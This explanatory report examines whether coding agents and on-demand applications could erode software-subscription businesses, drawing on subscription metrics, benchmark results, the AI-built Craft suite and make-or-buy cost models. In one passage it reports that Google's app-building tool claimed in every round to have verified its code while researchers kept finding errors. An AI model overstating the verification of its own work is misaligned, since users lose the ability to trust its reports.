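# How Generative AI Could Replace Software Subscriptions with Applications Built on Request

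## How software subscriptions make money, and why AI might change that

Software as a service (SaaS) is software that a vendor runs on its own or rented servers and that customers use over the internet, usually for a recurring fee. To track sales leads, for example, a company's staff log in to a website and work there. The company installs nothing, owns no copy of the program and loses access if it stops paying. Salesforce, which began selling customer-management software this way in 1999, was one of the early successes, and by 2023 SaaS had become the main way businesses got their applications. Software for payroll, accounting, help desks and video calls is now commonly sold this way.

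Generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or program code on request, has given customers another way to get an application. A person describes what the program should do in ordinary language, and a coding agent (an AI system that plans, writes, runs, tests and revises code over many steps with little human help) produces it. The result is an on-demand application, meaning working interactive software that an AI system builds in response to one customer's request. If enough customers use such applications in place of the ones they rent, SaaS vendors lose income. But customers who could build an application won't necessarily do so, and a company that does may well keep paying for the software it already rents.

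### Why renting has been cheaper than building

Writing a business application takes programmers, designers and testers, and their work costs about the same whether ten companies use the program or ten thousand. Adding a customer costs little, because most vendors run a single version of the program for everybody and keep each customer's data separate. Leaving aside the cost of selling, a vendor that spends $10 million a year on development and $200 a year on serving each customer needs about $100,000 a year from each of 100 customers to break even. With 10,000 customers, it needs $1,200 from each. A customer who wanted its own version of the same program would have to pay the whole development cost or make do with something much smaller.

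Klotz (2026) notes in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* that vendors spread the costs of operating software and complying with regulation, as well as the cost of development, over all their customers. This has historically favoured buying standard systems, such as those for core banking or personnel records. Companies have had better reason to write their own software when their needs were specific to them.

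The subscription fee covers more than code. The vendor hosts the program, keeps it available, updates it for everyone at once, answers questions, and patches security holes. It also maintains integrations, which are connections to other programs, such as the one that passes figures from an invoicing program to the accounts. The customer also has someone to hold responsible. Contracts for business software commonly promise a certain level of availability, and when the system goes down, the customer can call the vendor and, in a bad case, sue. Salesforce's *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report that US law requires of listed companies, states that customers expect high standards of security, privacy, legal compliance and availability. A vendor has an interest in stressing these things, but a company that builds its own replacement has to supply them itself or do without.

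Coding agents cut the cost of writing the program, which is the cost a single customer could least afford. A customer also needs far less software than the vendor had to write, because a program for one office can leave out features that only the vendor's other customers asked for. Much of the disagreement about SaaS is over how far the remaining costs will fall.

### The measures of a subscription business

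A hypothetical vendor will illustrate the terms that vendors and investors use. It has 1,000 customers, each paying for 20 employees to use its program.

A **seat** is one user's paid right to use a subscription product. At $30 a month per seat, each customer of the invented vendor pays $600 a month for 20 seats, or $7,200 a year. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, Microsoft's chief executive describes a seat as "a set of usage entitlements": vendors bundle an amount of use into a fixed price because the people who set budgets want certainty. The number of seats therefore depends on how many employees a customer has, and only loosely on how much work the software does.

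**Recurring revenue** is income that repeats each period unless the customer cancels. Here it is 1,000 times $7,200, or $7.2 million a year. Real vendors can earn nearly all their income this way. Salesforce (2026) reported that $10.7 billion of its $11.2 billion revenue in the quarter to January 2026 came from subscriptions and support. It also reported signed contracts worth $35.1 billion in revenue over the following twelve months, about 85% of its $41.5 billion revenue for the whole of the year just ended. A customer who decides today to build a replacement may go on paying until its contract runs out, so a vendor's revenue may not fall until some time after customers decide to leave.

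**Gross margin** is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of delivering the service, chiefly servers and support staff. If these cost the invented vendor $1.8 million, its gross margin is 75%. That 75% has to cover development and sales, and more of it remains as profit when more customers share the development cost. AI also changes this by raising the vendor's own costs. Nadella told Stratechery that cheaper hardware had let Microsoft add functions to its office software for more than a decade without raising the price. An AI agent that works around the clock uses paid computing the whole time, so software now has, in his words, a "real marginal cost". Vendors that put agents into their products will probably either charge for usage or accept a lower margin.

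**Churn** is the share of customers, or of recurring revenue, lost in a period. If 80 of 1,000 customers cancel during the year, customer churn is 8%. Revenue churn will be lower if the customers who left paid less than average.

**Net revenue retention** is this year's recurring revenue from last year's customers, divided by what they paid last year. *Dollar-Based Net Retention Rate* (2024), by the billing-software company Ordway, gives the example of customers who paid $10 million last year and pay $12 million this year, a rate of 120%. The measure leaves out new customers and combines gains and losses from existing ones. If the invented vendor loses 80 customers but the other 920 each go from 20 seats to 22, its net revenue retention is about 101%, which doesn't show the loss.

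Net revenue retention above 100% means that a vendor would grow even if it found no new customers. In the consultancy SBI's dataset, described in *How Market Leaders Reverse Declining NRR*, the average fell from 110.8% in early 2023 to 107.2% in early 2025. The sample grew from 45 companies to 80 in that time, so part of the fall may be due to the change in which companies were included. Most of the fall had happened by the middle of 2024, before coding agents were widely used, so on-demand applications can hardly have caused much of it. Because retention was already falling, a weak figure from 2026 isn't necessarily due to AI.

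### Three claims that people run together

Those who expect AI to hurt SaaS vendors may have any of three things in mind.

- **Self-building.** Customers use AI to build their own software and stop renting, or never start.
- **Seat compression.** AI agents do work that employees used to do, so a customer needs fewer employees, and fewer seats, in the same application.
- **New competition.** Young companies use AI to develop rival products quickly and sell them for less.

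On-demand applications directly affect whether customers build their own software. Vendors can also lose business from customers that don't build any. A bank that halves its support staff but keeps its help-desk software needs only half as many seats, and a law firm might switch to a cheaper subscription. The consultancy L.E.K. Consulting draws a related distinction between AI that carries out tasks on its own and AI that writes software, and it treats each as both a threat and an opportunity for SaaS companies.

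The three look similar in a vendor's accounts. Suppose the invented vendor has 1,000 customers, each with 20 seats at $30 per seat. Its net revenue retention would fall to 90% if 100 customers cancelled because they had built replacements. It would fall by the same amount if every customer dropped to 18 seats with no cancellations, or if the vendor cut its price to $27 to hold off a cheaper rival, with no loss of customers or seats. Customer churn would distinguish the cancellations from the other two cases, but someone would have to ask the 100 customers whether they had built replacements or gone to a competitor.

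Forgone purchases, where a company decides not to buy a product or feature because it could build the function itself, are even harder to detect. If the company was never a customer, its decision affects neither churn nor net revenue retention. The vendor sees only slower sales to new customers, which could also result from a weak economy or a poor sales team.

Stock market commentary has tended to treat the claims together. Bloomberg's *‘Get Me Out’: Traders Dump Software Stocks As AI Fears Erupt* reports that in early February 2026 the investment bank Piper Sandler downgraded the software companies Adobe, Freshworks and Vertex over what its analyst Billy Fitzsimmons called "the seat-compression and vibe coding narratives". (Vibe coding means having AI write software from plain-language requests.) In the same article, Thomas Shipp, head of equity research at LPL Financial, described the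 fear as one of more competition and more pressure on prices. It is reasonable for investors to combine the claims, because lost revenue matters to them whatever the cause. But this makes a fall in a share price very weak evidence of whether customers are building their own software.

### Where the idea came from

The argument that AI might do away with business applications reached a wide audience in December 2024, when Nadella spoke on a podcast with the investors Bill Gurley and Brad Gerstner. He described business applications as "essentially CRUD databases with a bunch of business logic", as transcribed in Windows Central's *Hey, why do I need Excel?*. CRUD stands for create, read, update and delete, the basic operations on stored records. Business logic is the set of rules for when those operations are allowed, such as requiring a manager's approval for a discount above 20%.

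He then predicted that the rules will move out of individual applications and into AI agents, which can work on several databases at once, regardless of which vendor supplies them. Once all the rules are in the AI layer, he argued, customers will start to replace the databases too, and the notion of a separate business application will "collapse".

Nadella's account differs from the claim that customers will build their own software, since a customer might write none and rent agents from Microsoft instead. Microsoft sells both AI and business applications, so it had something to gain from the forecast as well as something to lose. Nadella came closest to describing on-demand applications in an aside about spreadsheets, when he said that because AI can write and run code, at some point one could "generate all of Excel". Fisher (2024), in *Microsoft CEO*, noted that most of his comments about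 Excel were about making it more capable with a built-in AI assistant, not getting rid of it. In the same report, Ivan Landabaso of the investment firm JME Ventures found the idea compelling but doubted the timing. He thought that moving the rules out of existing systems would be slow and complicated, and that large companies depended on those systems so deeply that adoption could take years.

In *How Gen AI Could Disrupt SaaS*, published in Harvard Business Review in May 2025, Nishar and Nohria (2025) based the argument mainly on the rigidity of conventional business software. Such software takes users through steps fixed in advance, whereas generative AI can start from a goal and adapt the process to it. They wrote that the shift had already begun, citing the payments company Klarna and the manufacturer Siemens as companies moving from traditional SaaS towards AI-driven systems. A company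 may build or buy such a system, so their thesis, too, covers more than companies building their own software.

The word "SaaSpocalypse" became prominent in the first days of February 2026, as software shares fell sharply. Jeffrey Favuzza, who works on the equity trading desk at the investment bank Jefferies, told Bloomberg that "we call it the 'SaaSpocalypse'", which suggests that the desk was already using the word. He was describing how people were selling at any price. The immediate trigger was a productivity tool that the AI company Anthropic made for in-house lawyers. A lawyer who uses such a tool has not built an application to replace existing software, so the trigger fits seat compression or new competition better.

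Within a day or so, the explanation for the sell-off had shifted towards AI's ability to write code. Fortune (2026) traced the selling to an earnings call on which Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar, two executives of the data-analysis company Palantir, argued that AI had become so good at writing or managing enterprise software that many SaaS companies could become irrelevant. Palantir itself sells software to large organisations, so its executives were hardly neutral about other vendors' prospects. By May, Klotz was using "SaaSocalypse" (his spelling), originally a trader's word for the sell-off, to mean the prediction that companies would build in-house, at a fraction of the historical cost, the software they used to buy. Klotz judged that prediction overstated for most kinds of business application, though he reasoned from economic theory and current AI capabilities and had no data on what companies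 had done.

Nadella was more specific by June 2026. He told Stratechery that software was not dead, but that vendors had sold three layers together (the data, the rules and the screens) under one business model, which would have to change. In a second interview that month, Latent Space's *Satya Nadella* (2026), he defended the data layer, arguing that nobody needs to reinvent the general ledger, the central record of a company's accounts.

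His interviewers there said teams inside large companies were so excited by what they could now build that they were telling vendors they would leave. The interviewers wondered whether some would be back in six to nine months. Nadella replied that a company should buy software whenever building and maintaining its own would cost more at the margin. He stressed maintenance because AI will also find security holes in home-made programs, and somebody has to fix them quickly. He thought it would take one full budget cycle to see how companies balance building and buying.

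## How AI turns a request into a working application

Suppose a purchasing manager at a small furniture maker has quotes for metal brackets from six suppliers. The quotes came as PDFs, spreadsheets and emails. Only some prices include delivery, and two suppliers quoted in euros. She tells an AI system that she wants to compare the quotes by delivered cost per bracket and see how the ranking changes with order size.

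The result depends on the product she is using. A chat assistant may show a small calculator beside the conversation. An app builder will give her a web address where colleagues can log in, and a coding agent will give her a folder of program files. The assistant may also just read the quotes and tell her which supplier is cheapest, without making an application.

### From a prompt to a running program

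Her request leaves many details open, such as which exchange rate to use, whether to save the quotes and who may see them. The AI system settles these by asking her or guessing, and the result is a specification, a description of what the program has to do. *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on specifications of less than a page, written in the language of a non-technical user. The specifications for large business systems in *SaaSBench* (Ren, Zou and colleagues, 2026) averaged 4,363 lines and came with separate rulings on details such as what should happen when a user deletes a record.

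The model then writes the code. The quotes tool needs a screen with a table and a box for the order quantity, the calculation behind it, and a database if she wants to keep the quotes. The system runs the code in an isolated environment, often a container, a sealed-off workspace with its own files and programs. A mistaken command there shouldn't damage her computer or another customer's data. Tran and colleagues gave each model a container with a command line, a web browser and test versions of the login, payment and email services that real applications use. The model had up to five hours to finish.

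Code that runs can still give wrong answers. Suppose one supplier charges $4.00 a bracket plus a flat $300 for delivery, and another charges $4.50 with delivery included. The second is cheaper for orders under 600 brackets. A tool that ignored the delivery charge would appear to work but would always rank the first supplier as cheaper. An agent can catch the mistake by opening the tool in a browser, entering 400 brackets and checking whether it picks the second supplier.

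Models that did more of this checking tended to build better applications. Across 16 models, Tran and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between a model's use of the browser and its score, and the correlation was the same after they allowed for the time each model took. The number of code edits had almost no correlation with the score (0.09). Better models may just test more, so making a weak model test more wouldn't necessarily help it catch up.

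When a check fails, the agent reads the error, changes the code and runs it again. Once the user sees the result, she can ask for changes, such as a separate column for delivery charges. She can't rely on the system's claim that the application works. *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database* (2026) describes a database application of medium complexity built with Google's app-building tool. The tool claimed in every round to have verified its code, but the researchers still found design and programming errors. They eventually considered the application free of bugs, but only after a person had kept looking for faults.

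In *ViBench, a benchmark on vibe coding*, seven of nine models did worse when they had to add features to applications they had written themselves, and complete failures became much more common.

Once the manager has placed her order, she may not need the tool again. It is then a single-use application, an on-demand application made for one task or occasion and then discarded. If she wants it again next quarter, somebody has to host it, which means keeping the program and its data on a server, or at least on a computer where she can find them.

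### An interface inside a chat assistant

Anthropic's assistant Claude has offered a feature called Artifacts since 2024. Claude writes a program in a panel beside the conversation and runs it in the user's browser. The manager can type in 400 brackets, see the totals and ask for changes in the chat. She can also publish the calculator as a link for colleagues. At first, closing an artifact erased whatever the user had entered. Anthropic later let published artifacts store a small amount of data, enough for a list of quotes but hardly enough for a company's purchasing records.

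Claude often copies the prices in such a calculator from her documents, so they won't change when a supplier sends a new quote. A critic quoted by TechTarget similarly warned that users of AI-made dashboards may mistake figures from a static spreadsheet for live data and base decisions on them.

In November 2025, Google introduced generative interfaces in its Gemini assistant and in the AI Mode of its search engine. When a user asks a question, the model may answer with an interactive page that it designs for that question, even if the user didn't request an application.

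Anthropic went further with "Imagine with Claude", an experiment it opened to some subscribers for a few days in autumn 2025. Claude generated the interface piece by piece as the user clicked. If the manager had pressed a button to sort suppliers by price, Claude would have worked out at that moment what the screen should show next. This lets the user use the software in ways nobody planned, but every click needs the model, and she has no finished program to keep and run elsewhere.

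### A hosted application from an app builder

An app builder is a product that turns a plain-language description into a hosted application. *Agents Write Code Faster, Cheaper* names Lovable, Replit and Vercel as companies whose products let people with little or no coding experience build web applications from scratch. (How these companies make money is a separate matter.)

The builder can set up a database and user accounts as well as the screens. The manager's colleagues could log in and add quotes, and suppliers could enter their own prices through a form. The application would keep each quote until somebody deleted it, and it would stay online as long as the company paid for hosting.

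Accounts also create more opportunities for the model to make mistakes. A supplier should see its own quote but not other suppliers' quotes, so the database needs rules about who may read and change which records. Tran and colleagues sorted the failures in applications that had started successfully. In about 15% of these failures, the application stopped users from doing something they were allowed to do, most commonly because the model had set up such rules incorrectly. Another 20% involved sign-up, login or the user's role.

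### Software from a coding agent

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work on ordinary program files, either on the customer's computer or in a container that the AI company runs. The customer decides where to run the finished program. It can store as much data as the customer has room for and connect to any system if the customer supplies a password or key. The manager's tool could collect quotes from a shared mailbox and send the winning one to the accounting system. If she later cancels her coding agent subscription, she keeps the files and can still run the program, as long as it doesn't call an AI model itself.

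This form also allows the largest programs. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo) describes an OpenAI team that spent five months building an internal product with Codex writing all the code. The product came to about a million lines, including tests and documentation, and the team estimated that it took a tenth of the usual time. It had daily users inside OpenAI and a few testers outside. OpenAI sells Codex, and the people directing it were professional engineers, so a purchasing manager working alone shouldn't expect the same results.

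### When the assistant does the task itself

The manager may not need a tool. She can give the six quotes to a chat assistant, say that she wants 400 brackets and get back a ranked list. If the quantity changes, she can ask again. The assistant may write and run a few lines of code to do the arithmetic, but that code isn't an on-demand application because she never sees or operates it.

Using a general assistant directly could also replace subscriptions. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) searched for free, publicly available alternatives to 12 commercial products. For QuillBot, which rewrites sentences, it found none begun since February 2025, when coding agents arrived. This may be because a general assistant can already rewrite a sentence, but the paper didn't measure how many people use one for that.

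| Form | What it can store | Who can share in it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface in a chat assistant | Often only one session's entries; some products save a little more | The person who asked, and anyone with a published link | One session, or as long as the chat or link exists |
| Application from an app builder | Records, files and user accounts in a hosted database | Anyone to whom the owner gives access | As long as the owner pays for hosting |
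| Software from a coding agent | Whatever the owner's computers or servers can hold | Anyone to whom the owner gives access | As long as the owner keeps it running |
| Assistant does the task | The conversation and any file it produces | Anyone who receives the answer | The answer remains, with no program to run again |

### How well the systems build

Vibe Code Bench is the benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, closest to the manager's request. It has 100 specifications, including 31 for tools that a business might build instead of buying, such as one for tracking and approving procurement requests. After a model builds an application, a separate AI agent opens it in a browser and runs a list of tests. For a social network, one test is to create an account, write a post, comment on it and sign out. The application's score is the percentage of tests it passes, and the model's score is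 the average over 50 applications.

In March 2026 the best model, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 61.8%. It scored 77% on applications for personal use and 49% on business tools. It scored 71% on applications that needed neither payments nor email and 30% on those that needed both, although only seven applications needed both. Across all models, missing features were the most common failure, accounting for 47% of failures in applications that had started.

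Scores were far higher by October, when the nine recent models that Malo and colleagues selected from the leaderboard got between 86% and 92%. At that time an application passed a test if 90% of the steps worked. On 23 November Vals AI, which runs the benchmark, began to require every step to work (*Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1*, 2026). It also had a second AI model check each reported failure against screenshots and other records. When Vals AI marked the same applications again under the new rules, all the scores fell. On 3 December Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 83.5%. That is lower than October's scores because the marking is stricter, so it isn't evidence that models have got worse.

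A score of 83.5% is the average share of tests passed, not the share of applications that work. A model could reach it by failing one test in six on every application, or by building five perfect applications for each one that doesn't work at all. In March, the five best models scored zero on about 13% of their applications and 100% on only 9%. Vals AI still reports that no model consistently delivers applications that pass every test. ViBench counts only applications that are fully correct on the first attempt, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 46% and GPT-5.2 scored 42%. Both models date from around the beginning of 2026, and today's models would very likely do better.

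The applications are quick and cheap to produce. Claude Fable 5.2 took about 41 minutes and $22 of model use for each one. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 79.5% for $3.23, and a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 74.6% for 58 cents. These figures exclude the time a person spends writing the specification and checking the result. The models also had an easier start than they would with most customers, because the testers had already set up the database, payment and email services. The tests don't cover maintenance or security, and *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) points out that agents make design decisions that affect security with little human review.

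Rebuilding a whole SaaS product is much harder. For SaaSBench, Ren and colleagues wrote detailed specifications of 30 open-source business applications (ones whose code anyone may read and reuse) and asked agents to build equivalents from scratch, with a database, permissions and several components that had to work together. Each of the 5,370 checks runs only if the checks it depends on pass, so if logging in fails, the checks that need a login don't run. Claude Opus 4.7, working in Claude Code, achieved the best result, 20.7%.

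Ren and colleagues also examined 480 parts of the systems that two agents had built. In 63.5% of cases the software never ran stably, and in another 32.1% it opened but was missing large pieces. The agent got far enough for incomplete business rules to become the main problem in only 3.8% of cases. Scores were especially low for commerce and finance, where orders, bills and balances have to agree.

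Those models date from spring 2026. Vibe Code Bench scores rose so much between March and October under the same marking rule that 20.7% probably understates what agents can do now. But there is no reason to think the gap between a one-page application and a full business system has closed. Most of the difficulty was in getting many components to run together, and a customer who wants a small tool can avoid much of that.

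The research organisation METR measures AI progress on software tasks in general by estimating how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. This length was four minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 17.4 hours for a model released in April 2026, though METR's tests cannot reliably measure lengths above 16 hours. Malo and colleagues calculate that the length has doubled about every 129 days since 2023. For tasks that the April model completes 80% of the time, the length is only 3.1 hours. A customer who has to depend on the result would care more about this figure, and might want one based on an even higher success rate.

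METR no longer actively updates its series, which ends with the April models. If the trend had continued, models would reach tasks that take a 40-hour work week around the end of 2026, but the series ends too early to check this. Earlier extrapolation was too low. When Malo and colleagues fitted a trend to models released before February 2025, all eight later leading models exceeded it, typically by a factor of 3.6.

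The price of routine AI coding had already fallen sharply by August 2025. In December 2024, the cheapest run that solved at least 60% of the 225 programming exercises in Aider, an older benchmark, cost $186.50. By August 2025, it cost $4.80. The exercises are far smaller than an application, so these figures show how fast the cost of routine coding fell, not what a finished product costs.

### The Craft suite

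In October 2026 a public project used coding agents to build much bigger programs than a quotes tool. Brandon Thomas, a software engineer who heads the company ArtCraft, released free replacements for seven programs that Adobe rents out through its Creative Cloud subscription, including Photoshop, Premiere and Acrobat. The replacements run on macOS, Windows and Linux, according to gen-ai.news' *Someone Rebuilt Free, Open-Source Versions of Photoshop, Premiere, and Lightroom Using AI* (2026). On 7 October the project added five more, for Microsoft's Word, Excel and PowerPoint, the design program AutoCAD and the audio editor Pro Tools.

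Malo and colleagues collected the project's public records on 12 October, 12 days after the first applications appeared. They counted 2,633,601 lines of code in the Rust programming language and 11,760 commits, or saved sets of changes. At least 61% of the commits credited an AI tool, most often Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The true share may be higher because the credit is optional. Every application came with a file instructing agents to work on their own and consult a human only about licensing, publishing or secrets.

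| Application | Product it imitates | Lines of code | Project's own estimate of readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoCraft | Adobe Photoshop | 443,000 | 45% |
| FilmCraft | Adobe Premiere Pro | 372,000 | 56% |
| VectorCraft | Adobe Illustrator | 371,000 | 62% |
| EffectCraft | Adobe After Effects | 320,000 | 45% |
| LightCraft | Adobe Lightroom | 209,000 | 61% |
| PdfCraft | Adobe Acrobat Pro | 195,000 | 49% |
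| WordCraft | Microsoft Word | 155,000 | 60% |
| CADCraft | Autodesk AutoCAD | 146,000 | 38% |
| DesignCraft | Adobe InDesign | 123,000 | 47% |
| GridCraft | Microsoft Excel | 114,000 | 50% |
| DeckCraft | Microsoft PowerPoint | 111,000 | 55% |
| SoundCraft | Avid Pro Tools Ultimate | 73,000 | 40% |

The 12 days cover only public development, and several of the code histories begin before the release. Leong (2026), in *Dev Uses AI To Build Clones Of Photoshop And Entire Adobe Suite*, credited a lone developer, but outsiders soon joined in. By 12 October, 876 of them had proposed changes to the code and 2,075 had reported problems or made requests. The project's files had been downloaded 4.1 million times, but that figure includes automatic updates, so it isn't a count of users.

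According to the project's roadmaps, the 12 applications are a median of 50% ready for real work. Nine are in alpha (an early test version) and three are in pre-alpha. InfoQ's *Developer behind the AI-Built Adobe Clones* (2026) reports that Thomas promoted the Adobe replacements on Reddit with a forecast of roughly 100% parity within a month, then told the forum Hacker News that the project was "not anywhere close to ready". Popular AI's *ArtCraft review* (2026) reports that the developers at first emphasised how many of Photoshop's features PhotoCraft had, but now judge separately whether a person can do real work with them, which gives a much lower number.

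Popular AI tried the seven Adobe replacements and found the same difference. Simple jobs often went surprisingly well, while demanding ones exposed bugs, delays and missing functions. PhotoCraft coped with basic and moderate image editing, but its biggest weakness for professionals was complicated files in Photoshop's own format. ArtCraft's *PhotoCraft* page claims that 134 of 135 real Photoshop files were byte-for-byte identical after the program opened and saved them. Both may be right, because a program can save a file unchanged without being able to display or edit everything in it.

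The developers had 30,928 automated tests across the suite. The share of automated runs that succeeded ranged from 47% for GridCraft to 87% for VectorCraft, though some of these runs tested changes that outsiders had only proposed. InfoQ reports that PhotoCraft's roadmap lists an estimated 2,300 to 4,100 agent-hours of work before full parity. Twenty agents running day and night could do that work in five to nine days. But the estimate depends on the developers knowing what is still missing, and users had only just begun to report the gaps.

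The Craft programs are not on-demand applications, because nobody built them for one customer's request, but a customer can download one or have a coding agent adapt it. They also avoid much of what caused the agents to fail in SaaSBench. ArtCraft's *Crafting Apps* describes programs that work on the user's own machine and files, so they don't depend on a shared database or on permissions for many users at once. gen-ai.news' *AI Ambition* (2026) reported in November that Thomas regarded the Photoshop copy as a proof of concept and wanted to use AI to rebuild basic software and internet infrastructure.

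In mid-October, Popular AI judged that the suite could not yet replace Creative Cloud for most professionals, though it considered VectorCraft good enough for self-contained illustration work that can be delivered in open formats such as SVG or PDF. An illustrator who works that way might already manage without Adobe's program, but a studio that exchanges layered Photoshop files with clients every day could not.

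## When building costs less than subscribing

An illustrator who could manage without Adobe's program still has to work out whether leaving is worth the money and trouble. Economists call the choice between producing something yourself and getting it from a supplier the make-or-buy decision. Their theory of this decision long predates software subscriptions, and it helps explain why cheaper code doesn't always make building the better choice.

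### The make-or-buy decision

In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why companies exist if prices can coordinate the economy, as economists of the 1930s described. He pointed out that inside a company, a worker changes department because a manager tells him to, not because of prices. Coase's main answer was that there is "a cost of using the price mechanism", since buyers have to find out what suppliers charge and negotiate contracts with them. Long contracts are particularly difficult because the buyer can't yet know exactly what it will want from the supplier in a few years. An employer can settle such details later by giving an instruction.

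Coase concluded that a company tends to take on activities until organising one more costs as much as buying it on the market or leaving it to another company. This internal cost rises as the company grows, partly because managers with more to oversee use resources less well. So a company that can maintain one home-made program cheaply can't necessarily do the same for forty. At ten hours a month each, forty programs would need 400 hours a month, or about two and a half full-time employees.

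In a footnote, Coase also observed that most inventions change both the cost of organising work internally and the cost of using the market. The telephone, for example, would make companies smaller if it helped them deal with suppliers more than it helped them manage their own operations. Coding agents likewise help software vendors as well as companies that build their own software. Klotz expects vendors to put most of their savings into new features rather than lower prices.

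Williamson's Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), describes how he turned Coase's question into a predictive theory. Much depends on whether a deal requires a specific asset, meaning one that is worth less in another use or to another buyer. Suppose a vendor writes a program around the furniture maker's own rules for ordering brackets. Several vendors might bid for the job, but once one of them has done it, that vendor can't sell the program to anyone else, and the furniture maker would have to start again with a new supplier. If the rules later change in a way the contract doesn't cover, each side can take advantage of the other's dependence.

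The theory therefore predicts that companies will buy generic things and make highly specific ones themselves. Williamson reports that researchers had run more than 800 empirical tests by 2006 and that the results broadly supported the theory.

Most SaaS products are fairly generic, so customers' habit of renting them fits the theory. Klotz argues that coding agents make in-house development worthwhile at a lower degree of specificity. A company with slightly unusual rules may now be able to afford its own program instead of adapting its work to a vendor's. Customers have to count both production costs and the costs of dealing with suppliers, but Williamson was mainly concerned with the second. The theory is therefore less help in deciding whether to build something generic, such as a screen recorder, where the reason to build is that production has become cheap.

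### What each choice costs

Malo and colleagues set out the costs on each side for one customer and one workflow, meaning a task or series of tasks that the customer needs software for. Over *T* months, the cost of buying is:

Σ*p* + *I* + *A* + *S*

The Σ term is the monthly price, *p*, added up over all *T* months. *I* is the cost of integration, or connecting the product to the customer's other systems. *A* is the cost of administration, such as adding users and handling renewals. *S* is the cost of being locked in, such as having to accept a price rise because getting the data out would cost even more.

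The cost of building is:

*B*(θ) + *V*(θ) + *M* + Σ(*h* + *m*(θ)) + λ*F*(θ)

*B* is the cost of implementing the program, *V* is the cost of verifying that it works, and *M* is the cost of migrating to it from whatever the customer used before. Each month the customer also pays *h* for hosting and *m* for maintenance. λ*F* is the expected cost of failure, which is the possible losses weighted by their probability. *B* and *V* include charges for the AI model that writes and tests the code. Many finished programs never call a model, but if one does, *h* includes those charges.

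θ stands for the agents' capability. It appears beside implementation, verification, maintenance and failure because better agents could change all four costs. Malo and colleagues say only that better agents may make implementation cheaper. Whether the other three costs will also fall is, they say, an empirical question.

The building equation has no separate term for administration, but someone still has to add users and reset passwords in a home-made program. A customer should count that work as maintenance, or building will look cheaper than it is. The equation also omits lock-in. Klotz points out that a company that builds with AI owns its code but depends on an AI provider, which charges by use and may see the company's code and business rules. He considers this dependence weaker than dependence on a software vendor because the company can take its code elsewhere.

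The equations also give different results for existing subscribers and new customers. A subscriber can't recover what it spent integrating the product, and it would have to pay to migrate. A company that has never bought the product would still have to pay for integration, but may have little to migrate. For the same task, building can therefore be the better choice for a new customer while renting is better for a subscriber, which is a reason to expect companies to forgo new subscriptions before they cancel existing ones. Williamson applies a similar test to economic arrangements, presuming that an existing one is efficient unless somebody can describe a feasible alternative whose gains exceed the cost of putting it in place.

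### The substitution frontier

Malo and colleagues add a term, Δ, to the cost of building to account for considerations that are hard to price, such as convenience, control and trust. Δ can be negative, for instance if the customer would pay extra to keep its data to itself. Building is the better choice when its cost plus Δ is less than the cost of buying. The substitution frontier is the set of tasks for which a given customer could build and maintain acceptable software for less than it would cost to buy.

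Whether AI can replace a product such as Photoshop depends on what each customer uses it for. An organisation that rents a professional image editor may use it only to crop pictures, remove backgrounds and export files. A small program that does those things could replace the editor for that organisation, but it would be useless to a studio that retouches magazine covers.

Vendors, however, sell whole products. Suppose a company uses one product for five tasks and could cheaply build its own software for four of them. As long as it needs the product for the fifth, it keeps paying for it, so building the software may save it nothing. The company can save money if some employees never do the fifth task, because it can cancel their seats.

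A task can also lie inside the frontier for years without the customer acting on it. Malo and colleagues count a paid substitution only when a customer reduces or cancels a purchase, or documents a decision to build instead. They write that a proper test of the frontier would fix the task and the standard of acceptance before an agent starts building, then record every cost, including staff time and later maintenance. They offer their equations as a list of what such a test should measure, and do not claim to have measured the frontier or supply any estimates.

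### A worked example

In this example with invented figures, a company pays $40,000 a year for a program that sends purchase requests to the right managers for approval, and it spends another $10,000 a year administering it. The company connected the program to its other systems long ago, and the example assumes lock-in costs nothing. Keeping the program for three more years would cost $150,000, while building a replacement and running it for the same three years would cost $80,600.

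| Cost of building | Basis | Three-year total |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation (*B*) | One-off | $13,000 |
| Verification (*V*) | One-off | $8,000 |
| Migration (*M*) | One-off | $5,000 |
| Hosting (*h*) | $100 a month | $3,600 |
| Maintenance (*m*) | 10 hours a month at $100 an hour | $36,000 |
| Expected failures (λ*F*) | Spread over three years | $15,000 |
| Total | | $80,600 |

Building eventually saves $69,400. The company spends $26,000 before anyone uses the new program, then about $1,500 a month, including its expected losses from failures. The subscription costs about $4,200 a month, so building becomes cheaper after roughly ten months. A company that expects to reorganise its purchasing within the year would do better to keep subscribing.

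The saving depends heavily on maintenance. Each extra hour a month costs $3,600 over three years, so building stops saving money at about 29 hours a month. That is less than a fifth of one employee's time, and a company can only guess how many hours it will need until it has run the program for a while. If the custom program also needs as much administration as the subscription did, on top of the ten hours of maintenance, the saving drops to $39,400 and the break-even point to about 21 hours of maintenance a month.

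Errors in several estimates can add up. With 25 hours of maintenance a month and twice the expected failures, building would cost $149,600, only $400 less than the subscription. The extra maintenance alone would use up more than three quarters of the original saving.

The $15,000 for failures could represent a 10% chance of losing $150,000. If the program also paid suppliers, a serious mistake might cost $1 million. A 10% chance of that loss would raise the expected loss to $100,000 and the cost of building to $165,600, more than renting. A company that couldn't survive a million-dollar loss should probably stay with the vendor even if building cost less on average.

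Cheaper AI models would make little difference. Building a small web application in Vibe Code Bench with Claude Fable 5.2 costs about $22, so a hundred attempts would cost about $2,200. Most of the $13,000 would pay for people to decide what the program should do and connect it to the company's systems. If implementation were free, the total would fall by only 16%. To lower the total much further, agents would have to reduce the cost of maintenance and failures, which make up 63% of it.

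The company might still prefer to subscribe. Building would save about $23,000 a year, and some managers would pay that much to have a vendor to call when the system goes down.

### Why cheap tools offer little to save

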